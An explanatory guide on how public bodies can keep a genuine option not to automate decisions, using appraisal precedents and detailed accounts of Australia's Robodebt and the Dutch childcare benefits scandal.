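# How public bodies can keep a real option not to automate their decisions

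## What is the option not to automate, and when is it real?

An automated decision system is software that makes decisions about people or helps officials make them. Public bodies use these systems to work out who qualifies for a benefit and how much to pay, to select claims for fraud checks, and to score people for risk, such as the risk that a child will be abused at home. More recently, officials have used language models to draft letters, summarise documents and answer questions from the public. Sometimes the software decides a case alone, but often an official approves the decision. In *To AI or Not to AI*, a guide for public agencies from the US nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology, Srinivasan and Laird (2025) warn that people tend to defer to the software even when they formally have the last word.

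These systems work differently, which affects what a body has to find out before it decides. A rule-based system applies conditions that people wrote down. For example, it might pay a set amount if a household earns below a threshold and the child attends a registered nursery. The same facts always produce the same answer, and a lawyer can read the rules before anyone builds the system. But an error in a rule affects everyone in the same position at once. Australia's Robodebt, which raised unlawful debts against benefit recipients, ran on simple rules like these.

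Developers build a predictive model by fitting a statistical formula to past cases whose outcome they know, such as claims that turned out to be fraudulent. The formula gives each new case a score, and somebody chooses the score above which a case goes to an investigator. A lower threshold catches more fraud but also produces more false flags, meaning people whom staff or software wrongly select for investigation or sanction. Srinivasan and Laird recount that California's employment department bought a system to detect fraudulent claims during the COVID-19 pandemic, and its use led the department to invalidate 1.1 million claims, more than half of which were legitimate. Finding such errors takes a test on the public body's own cases, because reading the code would not reveal them.

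Language models are the newest of these systems. Developers train them on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The models can write a letter or extract the relevant facts from a messy file that no rule-writer could have anticipated, but they can also produce fluent statements that are false. New York City launched a chatbot in October 2023 to advise small businesses, and some of its answers described illegal discrimination by landlords as allowed. A public body that uses a language model for casework therefore needs somebody to check the output, which reduces the time saved.

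### Ways of saying no

The option not to automate is the possibility that a public body will decide not to build, buy or keep an automated system. Agencies face considerable pressure to automate from tight budgets, vendors' marketing and their own governments. By March 2025, thirteen US states and the District of Columbia had issued executive orders on AI, and most of the orders urge agencies to look for promising uses. Some rules counter this pressure, such as Virginia's requirement that its agencies establish that AI is the best of several options before they use it.

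*To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026), a study of why organisations drop AI projects, distinguishes non-development from abandonment. Non-development is a decision not to build a proposed system. Public bodies buy much of their software, so for them it makes sense to include decisions not to buy. Abandonment is a decision to stop building or using a system, before or after it goes live. Non-development costs little and leaves almost no trace, so outsiders seldom hear of it. Abandonment comes after the body has spent money and perhaps after the system has harmed people, and it is much more likely to make the news. Chappidi and Singh treat neither as good or bad in itself.

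A public body can also reject part of a proposal. Srinivasan and Laird give the example of a chatbot in which a language model interprets the citizen's question but the reply comes from a set of answers that officials wrote beforehand. Another option is to automate only favourable decisions, letting the software grant clear-cut applications at once while an official looks at the rest. The software's errors then cost the treasury money instead of depriving a family of income. But the recipient still bears the error if the body later reclaims money wrongly paid, and officials who see only doubtful applications may come to think that most applicants are doubtful.

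### Where a no can fall

A public body's first opportunity to choose not to automate comes when it defines its problem. If the problem is "claims take eleven weeks", the remedy could be software, more staff or a shorter form, but "we need AI triage" more or less rules out the alternatives. The later opportunities are the decision to fund a project, the decision to buy, the pilot (a limited trial, usually on real cases), the decision to go live and, when a contract or budget expires, the decision to renew.

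Srinivasan and Laird propose that agencies reconsider whether to automate at three points: before development or purchase, after testing, and while the system is running. Each time, the agency either stops or proceeds "for now". They warn especially against continuing because money has already been spent. The warning is sound, but the problem is only partly psychological, because each decision to proceed also adds to lock-in, the commitments of money, contracts, staff or reputation that make stopping harder. In the UK, for example, officials write three successive business cases for a project, and the last, the full business case, follows the procurement process. By then a supplier is waiting and the team has spent months on the tender. The agency can still stop at that stage, but doing so is much harder than it would have been a year earlier.

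Before a public body adopts a system, it can avoid automating by doing nothing, but by the time of renewal the system is already running and the body has to act to stop it. Whether it can stop depends on its fallback, meaning the staff, skills and procedures that let it do the work without the system.

Few organisations seem to have a set way of making these choices. Chappidi and Singh surveyed 28 practitioners across many industries, and most reported no particular process for deciding whether to build. The sample is small and was recruited through professional networks, so it is weak evidence of how common this is in government.

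### Two older versions of the same option

Governments faced this problem with roads and dams long before software. They added the option of not building to their procedures, with mixed results.

The US Congress' *National Environmental Policy Act of 1969* (1969), as it now stands, requires a federal agency that proposes a major action with significant environmental effects to first write a detailed statement covering a reasonable range of alternatives, including a "no action alternative". This statement is an ancestor of the impact assessments that some governments now require before software is used, which are structured questionnaires or reports on a system's likely effects on people. The wording of the Act favours acting, because agencies must analyse the negative environmental effects of *not* acting, but the clause doesn't mention the benefits. Alternatives must also "meet the purpose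 and need of the proposal", which the agency itself defines. If the agency describes the need as a new road, a literal reading rules out the no action alternative before any comparison.

The law requires thorough analysis but does not oblige an agency to act on the findings, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)*. Whether analysis alone changes decisions depends a good deal on when it happens. *The National Environmental Policy Act* (1997), a review after twenty-five years by the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees the law, was favourable overall. Managers who had learned to use the process found that the duty to consider alternatives made it easier to discourage poor proposals. But the review also found that some agencies consulted the public only after they had in practice decided,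 and that others treated the document as an end in itself. These findings are the impressions of supporters and critics who worked with the law, not a count of changed decisions. *Improving alternatives for environmental impact assessment* (Steinemann, 2001) attributes the difficulty to the fact that assessment typically starts after an agency has proposed a project and become attached to it, and that the earlier strategic choices that produced the project may never have been assessed.

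Requiring someone to describe the option not to act does not necessarily make it a real alternative. Polish law requires developers to describe what would happen if a project did not go ahead, but does not count that scenario as a "reasonable alternative", according to In Principle's *What is a "reasonable alternative" for a development project?*, a law firm's note.

Public investment appraisal has its own version of the option not to automate, called business as usual. *The Green Book (2026)*, the UK government's guidance on weighing the costs and benefits of spending proposals, defines this as the outcome to expect if current arrangements continue and the proposal does not go ahead. Officials draw up a long list of options, then shorten it by dropping any that fail to achieve the proposal's objectives. They always keep business as usual, even if it fails that test, as the benchmark for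 the other options.

The guaranteed place on the shortlist protects business as usual in one respect, because it forces officials to describe the present process honestly enough to compare it with something. But the guidance also holds that an option which does not deliver the objectives cannot be value for money, and the winner is chosen on value for money. Business as usual may therefore have no chance of winning, depending on how officials word the objective. The present process loses by definition if the objective is "introduce automated triage by next spring", but with some extra staff it might well win if the objective is "decide claims within four weeks, with no more errors than now". The UK government prefers objectives that name an outcome, but it accepts objectives that name a solution where a higher-level programme has already established the need, and it does not ask a project's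 appraisal to justify the programme above it. A department that has adopted an AI programme can therefore appraise ten AI projects correctly without once asking whether to automate, so any decision not to automate has to be made at the level of the programme.

HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025* (2025) acknowledged that business cases, by design, typically answer the question "what is the best way to undertake this project?", not which project is the right one. The Institute for Government (2023), a British think tank, found that less than a third of the time spent developing infrastructure projects goes to the early comparison of options, and that ministers and civil servants settle on favourites too quickly.

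The best figures come from Norway. Volden, Welde and colleagues (2024), in *Do nothing, do minimum or do something?*, reviewed the appraisals of 112 public projects and interviewed 41 experts who had taken part in such work. They found that 110 of the appraisals recommended a major construction project, in some cases where the benefits were low or uncertain. Doing nothing generally appeared as a point of reference, not as something the government might choose. Norway also requires outside reviewers to check these appraisals, and the reviewers recommended doing nothing, or doing the minimum, in 28 cases. The 110 should be read with caution, since a project that gets as far as an appraisal probably has something going for it. But this doesn't easily explain why only 2 appraisals did not recommend major construction when the reviewers recommended doing nothing or the minimum for 28 of the same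 projects. Construction differs from software, but the figures suggest that the problem comes from teams appraising their own ideas, which also happens outside construction.

### A working test

The test that follows is home-made. It draws on these precedents and on the guidance about AI, and it is not an established standard. On this test, a body's option not to automate is real if:

1. someone has the authority to say no;
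2. the facts reach that person before the body commits money;
3. a funded alternative exists;
4. the body fixed its no-go criteria in advance;
5. the body records the decision with its reasons.

Being able to object to a project is easily confused with having the authority to stop it. One practitioner in Chappidi and Singh's survey warned a client that a tool for extracting details from leases would produce false information. The client wanted an AI solution first, and the work continued. The warning was timely and relevant, but the practitioner had no power to stop the work. Robodebt, which went ahead despite legal advice against it, raises the same issue on a far larger scale.

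In this test, "facts" means mainly what the software does on the body's own cases and how that compares with the baseline, which is the measured performance, cost and error pattern of the existing process. If a ministry signs a three-year licence in March and receives its first test results in June, those results are unlikely to change the decision to automate, though they may still change the software's settings.

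Perhaps the least obvious condition is that the alternative needs its own budget. If a benefits office has a backlog of 40,000 claims and can only get money for software, turning down the software means keeping the backlog, so a conscientious manager will accept a mediocre system. The alternative doesn't have to be the old process unchanged. For fraud, Srinivasan and Laird list simple rules that flag anomalies, better tools for human reviewers, prevention and education, and stronger login security.

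A no-go criterion is a condition, fixed in advance, that ends the project or pilot if met. An example is "Stop if more than one in ten of the people flagged turn out to have valid claims", a limit the Californian system would have exceeded several times over. The criterion is fixed early because almost any result looks tolerable to a team that has worked on a system for a year. Srinivasan and Laird recommend such criteria and add a useful one for purchases, which is to treat a vendor's inability or refusal to answer questions about its product as a red flag.

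Recording a decision not to automate gets the least attention, even from people who favour it. Srinivasan and Laird want agencies to document their reasoning at least whenever they go ahead with AI, but only suggest that they consider doing so when they decide against it. Some governments keep an algorithm register, a public list describing the automated systems their bodies use, but a system that was never built has no natural place on it. Without written reasons, a decision not to automate is easy to undo, because if the proposal returns under a new director, nobody can say what was wrong with it or whether that has changed. Chappidi and Singh sensibly propose that organisations write down the conditions under which they would reconsider a dropped project.

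Authority matters most among the five conditions. A body that keeps poor records can still refuse to automate, but a body without the authority to refuse cannot, even if it meets the other four. Some purchases also need less scrutiny than others. The UK government asks that the effort of appraisal match a proposal's scale, cost, complexity and risk. A tool that corrects spelling in outgoing letters hardly needs a no-go criterion, but a system that selects families for investigation does, as the Dutch childcare benefits scandal showed.

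### When no is the wrong answer

Refusing to automate can still be the wrong choice. The existing process has its own delays, costs and prejudices, which are easy to overlook because nobody had to approve them. The UK government says that business as usual "does not mean doing nothing" and accepts that for some proposals it may be completely unviable. It also warns that a new project will look better than it is if officials exaggerate the costs and risks of the present, and worse if they understate them. Chappidi and Singh likewise count it as a possible loss when an organisation drops a well-designed system because of practical difficulties.

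The kind of task also matters. Srinivasan and Laird judged in 2025 that AI is poor at predicting social outcomes, such as whether someone will reoffend, but good at repetitive work and some kinds of writing. A body that refuses all automation on principle will therefore reject some of the better proposals along with the bad ones. For example, a pension office that takes nine months to pay widows may have a real option not to automate, but it uses that option badly if it rejects a tested rule-based calculator that would let it pay most of them within a week.

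## How did Australia's Robodebt go ahead despite legal advice against it?

Robodebt was a rule-based calculator too, with no machine learning. From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government used it to estimate what people on benefits had earned in past years, and to demand money from those whose estimated income was higher than they had declared. The estimates were unreliable for anyone whose earnings varied, and debts based on them alone were unlawful. Government lawyers had warned of this in 2014.

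Two departments shared responsibility for Robodebt. The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits and collected debts largely under the name Centrelink, devised the scheme. The Department of Social Services handled the policy and legislation. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence, later reconstructed what officials and ministers had known. The Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces the Commission's overview.

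### How averaging creates a debt

Benefits for people of working age in Australia depend on what they earn in each fortnight. Earnings up to a free allowance make no difference. Above it, the benefit falls by a fixed share of every extra dollar, called the taper. The law counts by the fortnight so that someone who has no work now gets help now. But employers reported wages to the tax office as a total for the year, or for a period of employment within it, so the tax office did not know what anyone had earned in a given fortnight. The designers of Robodebt filled this gap by assuming that people earned the same amount in every one. The process had four steps:

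1. The software compared the income that employers had reported for a past year with the income the person had declared to Human Services.
2. If the figures differed, Human Services wrote to the person, who had to go online and explain.
3. If the person did not reply, or confirmed the employer's figure, the software divided that figure equally among the fortnights of the period the employer had given, which was often the whole tax year.
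4. For every fortnight on benefit, the software worked out what the person should have received if the average had been their real income, and it treated any excess as a debt.

Suppose a woman receives benefits for 13 fortnights while she has no income, then finds a job, leaves benefits and earns A$2,000 in each of the next 13. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the year. The software averages this over 26 fortnights, assigning her A$1,000 in each, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. With a free allowance of A$400 and a taper of 60% (simplified figures), it calculates that Centrelink overpaid her by (1,000 − 400) × 0.6 = A$360 in each fortnight on benefits, or A$4,680 in total. She declared her income correctly and owes nothing. Human Services also added a 10% penalty to such debts, which would bring the demand to A$5,148.

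She could even trigger the debt by answering honestly. If she logged on and confirmed that she had earned A$26,000 that year, the software would average it, and nobody had told people this would happen. If her employer had given the exact dates of the job, the software would have spread the money over the right 13 fortnights and found no debt. Averaging does little harm when someone earns a steady wage over exactly the period reported. Human Services had used it that way before, usually with the recipient's agreement that the average matched their real income.

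### What the human checks had done

Before Robodebt, Human Services had compared its records with tax data for years, but staff used a mismatch only to decide which files to review. They reviewed about 20,000 a year, those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer read the file, contacted the person and, if the discrepancy remained, required the employer to say what it had paid and when. Under Robodebt, the software raised a debt unless the person could disprove it.

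The expected savings depended on this change. The government expected a package of measures in the 2015 budget to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt, which was to cover 866,857 possible overpayments from three past tax years. At 20,000 files a year, officers would have needed more than four decades to review them all. The Royal Commission found the estimate unsound because a discrepancy does not necessarily mean an overpayment, and because the files that officers had already reviewed for those years had probably yielded most of the money.

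Recipients had to do work that staff had previously done. They had to show what they had earned up to five years earlier, although the department's website had advised them to keep payslips for only six months. Some of their employers had since closed. The designers left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online.

### How the proposal reached the budget

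The officials who came up with averaging had the first chance to drop it. In a June 2014 minute, the compliance branch of Human Services proposed the idea and described legislation as no barrier. The officials relied on a section of the legislation that allows averaging only in particular circumstances, and the proposal's drafters were not lawyers. Macdonald (2023), in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*, recounts that an assistant director, Tenille Collins, had reservations about putting the proposal forward without testing it with policy, legal or outside experts. Her director shared them but felt he had no time to act on them.

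In 2014, Human Services also compared averaging with the existing process and found that just over 95% of the averaged debts differed from the amounts staff had calculated by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). That figure doesn't measure how large the differences were, and some may have been small. Still, the department made this comparison before it committed any serious money, which many public bodies never do. But it had not decided in advance what error rate would end the project, and work on the proposal sped up.

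In late 2014, Social Services' lawyers concluded that a debt calculated by averaging "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". LSJ, a magazine for lawyers, reported that the Commission found no evidence that the department passed this advice on at the time. But in January 2015, an official there strongly advised his deputy secretary, Serena Wilson, against the proposal, and the department sent Human Services its objections in writing. Mark Withnell, the general manager responsible for the proposal, forwarded them to two colleagues with the words "DO NOT FORWARD". He then redrafted the brief for the minister without the words "smoothing" and "averaging" or any reference to a change in the law.

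The final brief again mentioned the need for legislation, though the reason for it was hard to make out. Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services and later prime minister, signed the brief on 20 February 2015 and asked the two departments to work on the necessary changes. Officials could still have made the scheme lawful by asking Parliament to amend the law. But the amendment would have had to retrospectively change the basis on which people had received benefits years earlier, and the Commission thought this would certainly have met opposition. By 3 March the budget proposal no longer mentioned averaging, described legislation as unnecessary and promised no change in how the department assessed income. The Commission did not believe anyone closely involved could have thought the scheme itself had changed.

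Social Services had another chance to object, because the proposal went to Cabinet as part of its own portfolio's budget submission. The Royal Commission accepted Wilson's evidence that she had not known averaging was still in the plan, but concluded that she had avoided asking too closely because Human Services was resisting advice and the minister wanted the proposal. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), which investigated six people referred by the Royal Commission, found that Withnell had intentionally misled officials at Social Services while they were preparing the submission.

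On 25 March 2015 the proposal went to the Expenditure Review Committee, the group of Cabinet ministers that decides on spending. The committee could have refused it, but most members did not know there was a reason to. Robodebt was one element in one of 51 budget proposals from the portfolio, and ministers who had not followed its development could not have seen the legal problem from the text.

The Royal Commission found that the February brief had informed Morrison that averaging required legislation, and that he allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why this had changed. He called the findings against him "wrong, unsubstantiated and contradicted by clear documentary evidence", according to RealKM's *Robodebt royal commission findings revealed, individuals referred for criminal prosecution*. Marise Payne, the Minister for Human Services, had received a brief in January that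 raised a possible need for legislation, but the Commission thought she could reasonably rely on the later assurance.

Human Services had another chance to reconsider the scheme when it ran a pilot in May and June 2015. Staff tried the process by hand on 1,000 recipients and then on 1,600 more. About 60% never responded, far more than the budget estimates had assumed. Since the software was to average the income of anyone who did not reply, the result implied that most people would receive debts without any check on their real earnings. Staff drafted a brief on the pilot for the department's head, Kathryn Campbell, but Withnell stopped it. The Commission could not determine whether Campbell heard the results some other way. The scheme began on 1 July, the date the department had promised in the budget, with staff carrying out the steps until the online system was ready.

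### Warnings from 2016 to 2019

The online system went into full operation in September 2016. Human Services was soon sending 20,000 letters a week, the same as the number of files its officers had once reviewed in a year. By late January 2017 it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those the online scheme had covered. Some of them learned of their debt from a debt collector.

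People inside and outside government objected to the scheme. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, raised her concerns with managers in 2016 and wrote to Campbell in January 2017. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community organisations, wrote to the minister in December 2016 that averaging was producing inaccurate debts. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher, also criticised the method in 2017, and recalls in Austaxpolicy that he had thought Centrelink couldn't possibly have done such a thing. By July 2017 the minister knew that at least two people had died by suicide and that their families saw the scheme as a factor.

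The Royal Commission regarded the beginning of 2017 as the moment to abandon the scheme or change it drastically. This would have been practical, because Human Services had already paused parts of the operation to fix problems. Alan Tudge, by then the Minister for Human Services, improved the process by having staff check a case before the software averaged anyone's income, but he kept income averaging. The Commission accepted that he believed he was bound to continue by the Cabinet decision, which had been based on misleading information. It pointed out, though, that he could have investigated the problems and taken them to senior colleagues.

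Human Services had run the scheme for eighteen months without legal advice on whether it was lawful when its acting head asked for some on 6 January 2017. According to the Attorney-General's Department, the Commission found that Campbell had the work stopped because she was concerned that the Ombudsman, the independent official who investigates complaints against government, might discover that the scheme was unlawful. By the time the work stopped, Human Services' lawyers had found only weak arguments for averaging. Their chief counsel did not recommend an outside opinion, and the Commission inferred that she knew her superiors did not want one. The consultancy PwC also wrote a critical report on the scheme that year, and Campbell decided that PwC should not deliver it.

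The Ombudsman's investigation could have exposed all of this, but Social Services obtained a second legal opinion, from a lawyer who had worked on the 2014 advice. It supported averaging "as a last resort" and cited no legislation or case law. The department at first gave the Ombudsman only this opinion. When he pressed for earlier advice, officials sent both and falsely said that Human Services had changed the scheme in the meantime. His report in April 2017 concluded that the software's rules accurately reflected the law, and ministers cited it against their critics for two years. In 2019 he drafted a section on the legal doubts for a follow-up report, but Renée Leon, Campbell's successor at Human Services, persuaded him to remove it.

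Recipients could also appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed individual decisions. On 8 March 2017 one of its members, Terry Carney, ruled that averaged tax data could not prove a debt, and other members reached the same conclusion. Human Services did not appeal. It recalculated the debts in those cases from better evidence and continued to average everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so other recipients could not cite them. Accepting the rulings was safer for the department than appealing, which would have drawn public attention to the issue.

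In August 2018, the law firm Clayton Utz advised Social Services in a draft that the legislation did not permit averaging of this kind. The department paid the invoice but never asked for a final version, and nobody briefed the minister. The official who had commissioned the advice left the department without acting on it, and averaging continued for another fifteen months.

### How the courts ended it

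Madeleine Masterton applied to the Federal Court in February 2019 to review her debt. Government lawyers soon told the Department of Human Services that she had a good chance of winning. The department recalculated the debt to zero, which removed the need for a ruling. On the lawyers' suggestion, it also sought an opinion from the Solicitor-General, the government's most senior legal adviser on such questions. The department took five months to prepare the request. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General advised that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence that the person had earned a steady income over exactly the period reported. The responsible minister, Stuart Robert, received the opinion five weeks later.

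Meanwhile, Deanna Amato had brought a second case. The government settled it in November 2019, and the court declared that averaged income data could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed. The tribunal could correct one person's debt, but the court's declaration was public and dealt with the method itself. On 19 November the government announced that it would no longer raise debts solely on averaged income. It closed what remained of the scheme in June 2020.

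### What it cost, and who answered for it

Recipients began a class action, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia*, on the day of that announcement. In that case, Justice Beach (2026) put the unlawful debts at no less than A$1.763 billion, raised against about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them, which it later repaid. The budget had forecast savings of A$4.772 billion, including those from later extensions of the scheme. The Commission estimated savings of A$406 million and costs of A$971 million, a net loss of A$565 million.

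The court approved a first settlement of about A$112 million in 2021. The Royal Commission then uncovered documents that the claimants' lawyers had never seen, which suggested that some officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared whether it was. Two members of the class sought to appeal against the settlement in 2024, and the parties signed a new one in September 2025. Beach approved it on 23 June 2026. It provides up to A$475 million for claimants, on top of the first settlement, and up to A$73.5 million for legal and administrative costs.

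People who had repaid unlawful debts can claim a fixed A$1,750 without evidence of loss. Others can claim A$1,000 if they show that the demand harmed them. Anyone with larger losses can ask for an individual assessment, which allows up to A$50,000 for psychiatric illness. The settlement also covers close relatives who became ill after a death that a Robodebt contributed to. About 125,000 people have registered, according to the broadcaster SBS. The administrator expects to make the fixed payments by February 2027 and the assessed ones by July 2028, thirteen years after the scheme began.

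In a March 2026 report, the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Withnell engaged in serious corrupt conduct by misleading Social Services in 2015, and that Wilson did so by misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared the other four people, including Campbell and Morrison, of corrupt conduct, which is a narrower question than whether they should have stopped the scheme. It referred nobody for prosecution because the admissible evidence could not prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt and the law bars prosecutors from using key admissions made to investigators.

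### Reforms since the Royal Commission

Some of the reforms address the failure to give Cabinet the facts. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that every new budget proposal state whether it needs a change in the law, and that departments attach any legal advice on the question. Because a department could still obtain a friendlier opinion, as Social Services did in 2017, the Commission also wanted the proposal to state whether the Australian Government Solicitor, the government's central legal service, had reviewed the advice and agreed with it. The anti-corruption investigators reported that the government had since implemented the recommendations on the budget process, and they added none of their own.

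Reform of the law on automated decisions has gone more slowly. The Royal Commission criticised Parliament for authorising automation one statute at a time, without standards for which decisions agencies should automate. Its recommendations were less ambitious. The Commission asked the government to consider a common legal framework under which people could seek review of automated decisions, departments would explain in plain language how the process works, and outside experts could examine the rules and algorithms. It also proposed a body to monitor and audit such systems. All of these safeguards apply once an agency has decided to automate.

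In November 2024, sixteen months after the Commission reported, the Attorney-General's Department was still consulting the public on what the framework should contain. Amendments to the Privacy Act will introduce a narrower duty on 10 December 2026. Federal agencies and many companies will have to disclose in their privacy policies what kinds of personal information they use in software that makes, or substantially contributes to, decisions with significant effects on people. The woman with the A$4,680 debt could then find out that software had used her tax record, but the duty would not require anyone to consider whether software should raise debts.

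## Why was the Dutch childcare benefits system not stopped sooner?

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a predictive model to score applications for childcare benefit, but hardly anyone outside the authority knew that the model existed. Over the years the authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and ordered many of them to repay large sums. Parents complained about the letters and debts, which they could see. The model only chose whom to investigate, whereas the Robodebt software produced the unlawful debts itself. Officials did most of the damage afterwards by applying the law with extreme strictness, so refusing to build the model would have spared some of these families but would not have prevented the scandal.

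### How the model chose whom to check

The Dutch government refunds part of the cost of registered childcare, from a third for high-income families to 96% for those with the lowest incomes. About 583,000 households received this benefit when the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection regulator, investigated it. The tax authority's benefits office pays in advance and calculates the final amount later, so some parents always have to pay money back. The OpenGlobalRights article *Hollow rights victories?* reports that years of cutbacks had left the office unable to check claims thoroughly before paying. In 2013 the government gave the tax authority a larger budget on condition that it reduce fraud, and the model was introduced shortly afterwards.

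Amnesty International, in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), reconstructed the model largely from the regulator's findings. The developers compared past applications that the office had judged correct with others it had judged incorrect, and derived several dozen risk factors. Each factor that an application matched added points according to the factor's weight, and the total was the application's risk score. The office approved low-scoring applications automatically and sent those with the highest scores to an official. The office also suspended a family's payments as soon as it selected their application, before anyone had found an error.

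One factor in the model's risk score was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The government told Amnesty that this did not amount to using nationality as a risk factor, because the model did not distinguish between foreign nationalities. The argument is weak, since lacking Dutch citizenship was enough to raise an applicant's score. Low income also raised the score, as Dutch journalists reported in late 2021.

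The model was self-learning, so it adjusted to new cases without programmers writing the changes. Such a model can make an office's checking habits look like differences between applicants. Suppose that one in ten applications contains an error, whoever sends it in, and that staff have checked 100 of 1,000 applications from Dutch citizens and 400 of 1,000 from other people. They will find about 10 errors among the citizens and 40 among the others. If the unchecked applications count as correct, the recorded error rate is 1% for citizens and 4% for everyone else. A model built on these data selects more non-citizens for checks, the checks find more of their errors, and the next version is even more likely to select them. The figures are invented, but Amnesty described a loop of this kind.

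The official who received a selected application did not learn why it had scored high, but could still label the applicant a fraudster for even a small error.

### From a small error to a large debt

Parents had to pay part of the childcare bill themselves, and the benefits office treated this contribution as a condition for the whole benefit. A late or incomplete payment, or a missing signature on the childcare contract, was enough for the office to reclaim everything it had paid and stop future payments.

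If a mother on a low income has childcare costs of €12,000 a year, the government refunds 96%, or €11,520, leaving her to pay €480. If she can prove that she paid only €300 of her share, a proportionate reading of the law entitles her to 96% of the €11,820 that the nursery demonstrably received, and she has to return about €173. On the strict reading, she has to return the full €11,520. Poorer families faced larger debts because they had received more.

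If the office regarded a parent as a fraudster and was reclaiming more than €3,000, it assumed without checking that she had acted with intent or gross negligence, and refused to let her repay in instalments. According to Amnesty, it adopted the threshold solely to process thousands of requests for payment plans faster. The rule was as mechanical as anything in Robodebt, although it involved no model. Some families lost their homes because they could no longer pay the rent or mortgage.

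The office also did not give parents a proper hearing. It asked them for more evidence but often did not answer when they asked what was missing. Parents could hardly contest a decision without knowing which document was in dispute, and an appeal could take years.

Officials also investigated whole groups of people. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they searched the database for all Ghanaian applicants and investigated all 6,047 of them. A special anti-fraud team treated suspicions about a childminding agency as grounds for stopping payments to the parents who used it. Staff called families with Caribbean roots an "Antillean nest".

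Besides the model, the tax authority kept a blacklist called the "fraud signalling facility" (FSV, from its Dutch name). From 2013 it recorded suspicions, many of them unproven, about some 270,000 people, and officials in other parts of the organisation could consult it. People did not know they were on the list, though being listed could prevent them from getting a payment plan or help with their debts.

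### What refusing the model would have changed

Not building the model would have removed the risk score, the loop that reinforced it and the automatic suspension of payments to high scorers. How much this would have helped depends on what replaced the model, since the office could not have checked 583,000 households by hand and would have needed another way to choose. A random sample would have treated citizens and non-citizens alike and given the office an unbiased estimate of how common errors were, which it lacked. Officials choosing by instinct might well have picked many of the same families. Refusing the model would also have had a drawback, because families with low scores received their money without waiting for an official.

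If officials had chosen cases themselves, without a risk score, parents would still have faced demands for full repayment, because those came from how officials and judges read the law. The searches by nationality would also have continued, since officials needed only a database and a spreadsheet for them. Parents would have had at most a slightly better chance of being heard. An official could at least have told a parent why he had chosen the case, but parents in the group investigations, which involved no score, got no explanation either.

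Amnesty itself calls the model a small part of the scandal, though an important one. The compensation rules point the same way. In deciding whether the office had been biased against a parent, assessors look for five things, which the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter from the finance ministry to parliament, lists:

- stopping the benefit without an individual assessment;
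- demanding too many documents;
- a zero-tolerance investigation;
- not asking for information that was evidently missing;
- refusing or cutting the benefit over the slightest irregularity.

None of these mentions a risk score. This does not prove that the model did little harm, because assessors work from case files and parents' accounts, where a score might never appear, and a score may have triggered the treatment they found. But even a family selected by a perfectly fair model would have faced the same demand for full repayment.

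The office could also have kept the model and rejected parts of the process. It could have continued payments until an official found an error, shown officials the reasons for a score, and dropped citizenship as a factor. Amsterdam later tried to build a fairer fraud model for its own welfare applicants. None of this would have helped the mother with the €11,520 debt once an official had opened her file.

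### Who warned, and what changed

Complaints began with the group investigations. Nextens, a Dutch tax publisher, reports that in 2016 a childminding agency in Eindhoven discovered that the tax authority was recording parents' second nationality in a spreadsheet. A nursery in Almere complained that half of its parents had lost the benefit, almost all of them of foreign origin. Around the same time, four official advisory bodies warned that the benefits system's design could quickly push people into serious debt. The benefits office changed little in response to these complaints and warnings.

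In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the benefits office, advised its managers in a memo that the office had wronged the parents in the Eindhoven case and should compensate them. The managers could have acted on her advice but set it aside, as happened with the Australian lawyers' advice in 2014. Parliament did not receive the memo until October 2020.

The Dutch National Ombudsman publicly reached a similar conclusion that August in a report on 232 families from the Eindhoven case. He criticised the office for treating them with disproportionate harshness. The report established that the parents had a legitimate grievance, but the office still treated the case as an isolated one, and compensation did not come for more than two years. The Ombudsman had examined how the office treated the parents, so his findings did not call the model into question.

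In 2018 the newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws brought the affair to national attention. Members of parliament, notably Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, pressed ministers for documents but often received incomplete answers. Their persistence and the reporting widened a dispute about one childcare agency into scrutiny of the whole benefits office. In November 2019 an advisory committee recommended compensation for the Eindhoven parents, and the responsible state secretary, Menno Snel, resigned the next month.

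The most important change for parents came from the Council of State, the highest court for disputes with the government. For years the Council had accepted the demand for full repayment, which let the office say that it was only applying the law. In October 2019 the Council reversed its position and ruled that the office could take proportionality into account, so a mother with €180 missing no longer had to lose €11,520. That ruling, which did not concern software, removed a larger cause of harm than switching off the model did.

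The regulator was the first outsider to examine the model in detail. It acted on the complaints from Eindhoven and Almere and visited the benefits office in April 2019. During the inquiry, the Dutch IT magazine Computable covered joint reporting by RTL and Trouw on possible ethnic profiling. The regulator published its report on 17 July 2020, about four years after the Eindhoven agency had found the spreadsheet. It concluded that the office had broken privacy law in three ways. The Tweede Kamer (2020), the lower house of parliament, questioned the state secretary about the findings in September.

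The tax authority shut its tools down one at a time:

- In October 2018 it stopped using citizenship as a factor in the model.
- In February 2019 it stopped using nationality to search for organised fraud.
- On 27 February 2020 it switched off the FSV blacklist.
- In mid-2020 it stopped using the model altogether and erased the records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities.

The model kept running for well over a year after the office removed its most obviously discriminatory factor. The office kept its records of second nationalities for even longer after January 2014, when it should have deleted them, according to Computable. In February 2020, a court in The Hague had also struck down the law behind SyRI, a separate system for detecting welfare fraud.

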